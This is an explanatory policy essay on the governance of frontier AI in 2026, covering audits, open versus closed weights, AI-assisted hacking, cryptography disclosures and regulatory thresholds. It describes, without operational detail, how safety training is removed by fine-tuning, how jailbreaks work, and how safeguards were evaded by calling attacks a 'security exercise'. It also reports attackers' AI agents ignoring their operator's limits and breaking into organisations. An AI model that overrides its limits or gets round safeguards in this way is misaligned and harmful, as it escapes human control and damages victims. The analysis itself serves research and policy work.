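Much of the published research on AI safety has depended on this freedom. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most academic work on evaluating AI systems had used models whose weights, data and methods were openly available. In a 2026 review by Charnock and colleagues, the evidence that white-box tests find hidden behaviour came from open models. These are experts' descriptions of their field, not counts of papers. Still, it is hard to avoid relying on open models for any work that needs the weights, including most research on how networks function internally.

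In a 2025 study, Zora Che and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models that had been given extra training to forget dangerous knowledge. The knowledge came back within 16 steps. A tester with only black-box access might well have concluded that it was gone.

Even with open weights, a researcher who lacks the training data usually cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it before. Large models are also expensive to examine. Renting 18 H100s, the minimum needed to run Kimi K3, would cost about $26,000 a month at $2 an hour each. Recording the model's activity or computing gradients takes more memory.

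Downloaders also cannot interview Moonshot's staff or find out the results of its own tests, and each company that hosts the model may add different filters and tools. Findings about an open model may not hold for Claude or GPT-6, whose developers used different training data and keep their methods secret. Open weights are therefore very useful for developing audit methods and checking open models, but they cannot replace access to closed ones.

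### Why developers limit access, and what might help

Developers worry most about theft and trade secrets, and even modest grey-box access can reveal something valuable. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a table W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

A language model gives a score to each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the network's width, d, is usually a few thousand, and the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways, however many prompts someone tries. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this fact to work out d for some of OpenAI's models through its API. The width gives a hint of a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

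Charnock and colleagues list other concerns. An evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards, or leak a method for getting past the filters. People who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. The developer's staff have to prepare the access and answer questions, often just before a release.

Evaluators can also cause harm through mistakes. AISI had given agents internet access in the July test so they would have the tools a real attacker has. After the incident, it paused its riskiest security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design before resuming most of the work around the start of October. Developers have reason to ask for precautions like these before handing over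 a model without its safeguards.

An evaluator can run white-box analyses through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other industries let outsiders read sensitive documents in a supervised room or on a company laptop, and separate the people who see trade secrets from those who might use them. Standard terms would save staff time, as would having one employee handle all of an evaluator's requests.

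A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the results they have agreed on come out. This prevents the evaluator from copying the weights and the developer from seeing the questions and training the model on them. Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system on Nvidia H100s with software called PySyft, but so far only with small models that no customer uses. Enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and similar cryptographic methods are too slow for the largest models.

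Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually pays them. Arthur Andersen had strong financial reasons to please the energy company Enron, which it audited before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms avoid depending on any one client and that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine. But an audit firm will find it difficult to avoid depending on one client when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

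### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests but is less specific about access. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They read AL1 as the minimum, partly because the Code requires developers to let outsiders study the versions of a released model with the fewest safeguards, but a developer could argue that the Code requires less.

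Apollo Research notes that the Code is more specific about a company's own evaluators than about outside ones. Internal evaluators should have access to the model's internal activity and gradients where appropriate. Guidelines that extended the same access to outsiders would settle much of the argument over white-box access in Europe.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Audits are currently voluntary, so developers can decline them. How much the public learns from the required audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. At AAL-1, auditors would take most of the company's statements on trust, so a company could pass while hiding a model or a training run.

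A year is also a long time between audits, since developers release new models every few months and change filters and tools even more often. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse when either changes substantially. Developers and auditors would first have to agree on what counts as a substantial change, which they have not yet done.

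## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private partly to protect their business, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined the strategic effects of openness in 2017. According to a 2024 essay from the London think tank Chatham House, he expected open code, research and platforms to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, and saw centralised control as a risk. He worried more about the long term, because if every developer knew what the leader knew, the race would be closer and the leader would find it harder to stop and make a very powerful system safe.

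Elizabeth Seger and colleagues turned to the release of weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had mostly been beneficial so far, but that some models of the near future might be too dangerous for it. For those, they proposed other ways to get the benefits, such as special access for researchers and auditors. The argument against releasing such a model has four steps:

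1. Some abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing biological weapons, can do great harm.
2. Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.
3. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.
4. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on someone else's private machine.

The points about recall and monitoring are hard to dispute, because a developer does not control the copies that others download. Experiments now provide good evidence that people can remove safeguards. The evidence of great harm is strong for hacking and much weaker for biological weapons. Even if all four steps of the argument hold for a model, whether to release it also depends on what attackers and defenders could do without it.

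### What attackers have done

A published security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs before users have installed the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this delay, known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days.

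Attacks like these used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed frontier model. The $1,000 figure understates their full cost, because Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparation. It spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome without success.

Real attackers have also used an open-weight model on a large scale. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person's AI agents broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries. Half of the organisations were schools. The count comes from the security company GreyNoise. The agents ignored their operator's list of 28 countries to avoid, so even the attacker did not fully control the attack. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had discovered a tool built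 for the task Epoch AI had tested, though such a tool need not use an open-weight model.

For biological weapons, the case rests mainly on developers' own warnings. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several. Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. These warnings are a reason for care, but they are predictions, and no known attack supports them as the 395 break-ins support the concern about hacking.

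### Why safeguards do not last

When a lab with a closed model notices misuse, it can ban the customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can correct a fault in their own services for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

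*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models still refused harmful requests after someone had tampered with them. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. It also required the model to keep at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that complies but has become useless poses little threat. At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on every model, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

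Designers often report that such defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other people have tested them, the best have lasted only several hundred. The 21 models were small, with at most about eight billion weights, but there is no obvious reason why safety training would be harder to remove from larger ones.

Attackers may not have to remove a model's safeguards. Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through commercial services and told the model that the work was a security exercise. No provider's safeguards stopped the attacks, including Z.ai's. The use of commercial services makes the experiment weaker evidence about private copies, because a host that monitored its customers could have noticed the attacks. The result also means that hosts of open-weight models are not yet using the controls they have. If they did block an attacker, the attacker could still download the weights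 and run the model on a rented server.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the filtered models that resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each training document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass at once.
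2. A small neural network reads the rest and removes those that seem dangerous.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the list had caught. The full filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, over ten times as many as earlier methods could withstand.

The method has important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. The amount of retraining was also modest. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, 300 million tokens on a model of 6.9 billion weights take

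6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or about nine hours on one H100. A well-funded attacker could afford far more, although collecting suitable text would be harder than paying for the chips.

Filtering also works poorly against hacking. A developer can remove a few biology topics without making a model worse at other things, but a model that finds and repairs software faults needs much the same knowledge as one that exploits them. Z.ai even trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

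### A head start for defenders

If a model can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, its developer can give defenders access first. An early form of this practice, called staged access, dates from 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives chosen defenders early access to a frontier model so that they can find and repair flaws before others exploit them. OpenAI has a similar project called Daybreak. In September 2026, OpenAI also decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

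Early access can help defenders a great deal. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks of work with Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Access alone is not enough, however. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's later progress partly to better models and partly to its engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

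The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work and how soon attackers get an equally good model. Suppose that defenders repair a third of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, the share still open to attack is

(2/3)ᵗ

which is 20 per cent after four months and 6 per cent after seven. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. A lead of this length is useful even though it is short, and a few extra months make a large difference. The rate of a third a month is invented, and it would be much too high for old hospital equipment that nobody updates.

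Open-weight developers can give defenders a head start too. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On the assumption above, 82 per cent of the flaws would still be unfixed after two weeks. The partners could warn Z.ai about serious dangers but had little time to repair other people's software.

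### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets their most capable hacking models, and require organisations to register. They have good reason to choose companies such as Mozilla, whose repairs protect many people. But a vital package may have only one full-time developer, as OpenSSL once did, and that person may not know whom to ask for access. In August, more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These services need help, but few have security engineers who could make good use of early access to a model.

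The choice of which companies get early access also affects competition. A company with early access can secure its products before its rivals do and learn what the next generation of models will be able to do. A lab that also sells services to these companies has a commercial reason to favour its best customers. Published criteria and an independent body to hear complaints would make favouritism easier to detect.

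Government officials are also involved, but mostly in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration has not explained these decisions, so people outside the labs and the government cannot judge whether officials were preventing serious harm or being too cautious.

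### What a release adds

A common reply to the argument for closure is that it blames models for harms that would happen anyway. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

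If a model is not released, people could still do harm with search engines, textbooks, hired experts, closed models and the open-weight models already available. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that most studies of misuse had not compared the harm from a release with the harm that people could do without it.

The Firefox experiment suggests a real marginal risk, because few attackers previously had the skill or access to exploit the patch gap, and GLM-5.3 made it possible for about $1,000 once the preparation was done. However, Epoch AI did not compare GLM-5.3 with a human expert or with other open-weight models on the same task. The 395 break-ins are harder to interpret, because criminals attacked unpatched servers before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of these organisations they would have reached without it.

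By this test, most releases add little risk. If one open-weight model can already carry out an attack, releasing a second with the same ability hardly changes the danger. The concern therefore applies mainly to the first open-weight model at each new level of capability, and a developer whose model is well behind the best open-weight model can responsibly release it.

But the test can justify a series of steps that nobody would have accepted all at once. Suppose ten developers each release a model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its own release added almost no risk, yet together they have given everyone a much more dangerous model. An assessment should therefore consider the whole series as well as the latest release.

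A full comparison must also subtract the harm that a release prevents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, though a critic quoted in the same Next Web article thinks this is overstated. Defenders can also run an open-weight model on private data without sending it to another company. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and nobody else seems to have settled the question.

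Defenders can also reduce the danger without restricting any model. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which shortens the patch gap, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. These measures also work against attackers who use closed models.

### Power held by a few

Restricting the best models also gives more power to the companies that control them, a drawback that the four-step argument leaves out. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that this concentration is itself a safety problem. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study.

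Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make. The example is a good one because a customer using an API is unlikely to detect such a change, while someone running downloaded weights doesn't have to worry about it.

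Konwinski also argues that safety depends on finding and correcting mistakes, which works better when many people can look for them, as in medicine and aviation. This supports wider access for researchers, but not necessarily publishing the weights. Regulators in both fields let many people study accidents and side effects, but still decide who may sell a drug or fly passengers. Konwinski does not ask for openness regardless of the risks either. He proposes a shared research centre with public and charitable money, large amounts of compute and access to the best models. Its budget would be smaller than the labs', but it could try ideas that they neglect.

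Chatham House goes further and would make decentralising AI a goal of public policy, comparable to breaking up monopolies. Its essay argues that openness helps outsiders find bias and security problems, and that licensing developers could leave the field to the largest ones. It also notes that the companies asking for restrictions on safety grounds often stand to gain from them. That is a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but it does not make them wrong. The essay called most fears about AI uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated, a view that was easier to defend in 2024, before GLM-5.3 and the attack on 395 organisations.

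The reply from the labs' side is that a few developers are easier to oversee than many. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of releasing a very dangerous model by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers makes one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 10 per cent for five developers and 64 per cent for 50. A regulator can also put inspectors in five companies much more easily than in 50. Chatham House credits the legal scholar Frank Pasquale with a similar strategy of accepting "digital gigantism" and concentrating on regulating the giants.

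The calculation is sound, but it counts only accidental releases. Five companies with exclusive control of a dangerous technology could misuse it themselves, and they would have more money and influence with which to resist the regulator. A thief who copied the weights from one of them would have a technology that everyone else lacked. The argument also depends on effective oversight of these companies, but most outside audits are still voluntary and shallow. Finally, it depends on other developers near the frontier keeping their models closed too. If OpenAI and Anthropic do so but Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs a few months later, the technology's spread is delayed, but the number of developers doesn't stay small.

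### The cryptography findings of 2026

A dispute over encryption in December 2026 tested many of these arguments. Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. A computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers, p and q, to get

N = p × q

but with large enough primes, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover p and q from N in any reasonable time. If someone found a fast method, every system that relied on this problem would be weaker at once. There would be no faulty line of code to correct, and the owners would have to move to encryption based on different mathematics. The US standards body NIST has already approved such replacements, called post-quantum standards because they are meant to resist future quantum computers.

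Anthropic published its earlier discoveries in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at this work at an ideal time, because experts were still choosing the new standards and any weakness they found would keep a bad one from coming into use.

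On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

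The labs told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks. This is staged access to a discovery instead of a model, and the argument from irreversibility applies even more strongly to a discovery. A mathematical idea may fit on a few pages, so it is far easier to copy than a large model, and it cannot be taken back once people have read it.

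A day earlier, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had responded to the growing alarm with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, so that their owners have time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and because mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography. Even so, the labs' own statement supports her view that such discoveries are hard to contain, since two of the labs made them independently within months and a third could do the same.

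The labs quoted Goldwasser with approval, and their published positions are close to hers. The sharper disagreement is with the NSA, which wanted the research to slow down. Two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had done so, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The labs may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing to test models before release, but outsiders cannot check this.

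The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do this kind of sensitive work, and a right to see important findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the government should decide "who sees what when", but called encryption a special case. The arrangement shows that officials can quickly reach a few large labs, which supports the argument for having few developers. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might have reasons to use a weakness before helping others fix it. Academic cryptographers without clearance could not check the findings or help judge how urgent they are.

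The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Controls on AI labs would be no easier to extend to someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to look for weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in this kind of mathematics, as they do in hacking, organisations that planned to spend several years on the change will be too late.

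## How governments decide who may train, release and inspect models

The developer of a closed model can delay it, limit it to chosen customers or withdraw it, and a government with enough power over the developer can force any of these steps. Governments have much less control over weights that people have already downloaded, but they can still influence who gets the chips to train the next model, who may offer a downloaded model to customers, and what developers must disclose. Some of these measures strengthen the largest companies, and others weaken them.

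### American tests before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
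3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off that draft's signing in May after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI.

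On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government used a compulsory power to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

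OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 while those controls were in force. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. In July the administration approved a broad launch.

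The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its newest products will agree to a "voluntary" request. A White House official denied this to CNBC and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of Trump, but its main evidence comes from statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which are hard to reconcile with the official's description.

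Officials also want to influence who gets early access. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, a government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would in future have to approve the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. This could stop a lab from favouring its best customers, but officials may also show favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party's national committee a new model before an election and refuses the other party.

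### Why the framework left out open models

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that officials were still considering whether to extend it to open-weight models.

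The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay of up to 30 days, but some did not welcome it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that asked the White House to publish the rules. The rules were still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Labs that have read them can plan releases around them, which newcomers cannot do.

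The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends exempting open models from the US government's AI risk review. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so the same review would create paperwork without equal protection. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that any reason for checking closed models also applies to open ones. It also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them within minutes.

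The case for including open models seems stronger. The executive order calls for a test of what a model can do, and a tester can measure that with the safeguards off. The test would also be more valuable for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it if the government finds a problem after release. But a review before release would not constrain Moonshot or Alibaba, which do not depend on the goodwill of the US government.

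### The debate on Chinese models

The US administration had been considering measures against Chinese developers well before Kimi K3. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and the other firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

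Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, and Sacks called its performance "concerning". Unlike supporters of a ban, he mainly blamed American rules, writing that the United States would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down". On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter urging Washington not to crack down on open-weight AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign and would gain most from a crackdown. The signatories also had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models and Microsoft rents chips out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a paper that the company had ever wanted open models banned, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*.

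Three days after the letter, Moonshot published K3's weights, and anyone in the United States could download them. A later restriction could therefore affect new releases and commercial services, but hardly the copies already in private hands. Officials have considered several tools:

| Tool | Whom it would bind | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans who deal with the listed developer | Approved by a panel but not used |
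| Liability for security breaches | US companies that host the models | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
| Security warning | Nobody, but it might discourage users | Considered by the NSA and another office |
| Limits on government purchases | Public agencies and their suppliers | Some restrictions |
| Public disclosure | US companies that use the models | Under discussion |

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes an Entity List entry as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. An entry normally limits what people may supply to the listed company, so it is less clear how it would apply to someone who downloads a free file and sends nothing back. Liability for hosts would be easier to enforce, but it would probably concentrate the market for running open models, because a few large cloud providers could bear legal risk that many small hosts could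 not.

Reports since then differ mostly in emphasis, and the administration has not adopted a ban. In late August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering one. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that officials had not used the Entity List and that Washington was turning to purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. A Reuters story from November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, but it did not report a decision to rule out a ban.

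The disclosure plan would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and told Reuters that it runs only a limited number of Chinese models, all through American providers. Two Republican House committee chairmen are investigating Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on a version of Kimi. One of them, John Moolenaar, thinks risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines. He has a point, since a hidden backdoor would be in the weights the company downloads, although private hosting does keep customers' data away from the developer.

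A disclosure rule would let companies keep using the models, and customers might find it useful. But its purpose is to embarrass companies into stopping, and they would find few open alternatives that are as good. The government has had the same difficulty, since one of its websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. That fits the administration's decisions up to November, though a wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing would explain them equally well.

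### Chips and export rules

American chip controls first applied to shipments, so a Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The requirement depends on who uses the chips, wherever they are, and binds the companies that supply and operate them.

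The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. A simple calculation shows what that would mean for people who rely on its weights. If a model is L months behind the closed frontier when it comes out, and the next one follows T months later, the average lag in between is

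L + T/2

If L is three months and T is six, the average is six months. If T doubles and L stays the same, the average is nine months. L would probably grow too, because Moonshot would have less compute for each model.

Chinese chips could soften the effect. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that K3 works on Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 and that a computing platform has adapted it to Huawei's Ascend 910C. This compatibility helps with running K3, but it is weak evidence that Moonshot could train K3's successor on such chips. Moonshot has not said which chips it used to train K3.

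The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI, and it may well do so. It also threatens the main source of strong open-weight models, which could weaken the bargaining position of American companies that use those models to avoid paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

Controls on weights have affected only closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes a Biden administration rule from January 2025 that covered the export of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. American export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain, so publishing a model's weights exempts them.

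China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

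K3 and earlier releases therefore seem safe. A model Moonshot has not yet published is not "already public", so its first release might need one of the simplified licences, depending on the final text. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Beijing has good reasons to allow most releases, since Xi Jinping has publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source. But the procedure would let officials block the release of a particular model, and foreign users could do nothing about it.

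### Thresholds in California, New York and Europe

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful models without burdening universities and start-ups need a way to decide which developers to cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses computing power and revenue. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and requires them to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

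New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

EU law depends more on training compute. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer, regardless of revenue, must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The table applies the thresholds to models whose training compute is known or estimated.

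| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 | About 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

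The figures for Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are based on Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for the closed models. If they are roughly right, K2.5 fell outside the systemic-risk rules although it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. A compute threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but it misses developers who reach nearly the same ability with less computing. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

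Fixed thresholds also cover more developers as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they increase tenfold in

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

A computing threshold that only the leading developers crossed when lawmakers wrote it may soon apply to much smaller companies. California's revenue test guards against this, while the EU would have to raise its threshold.

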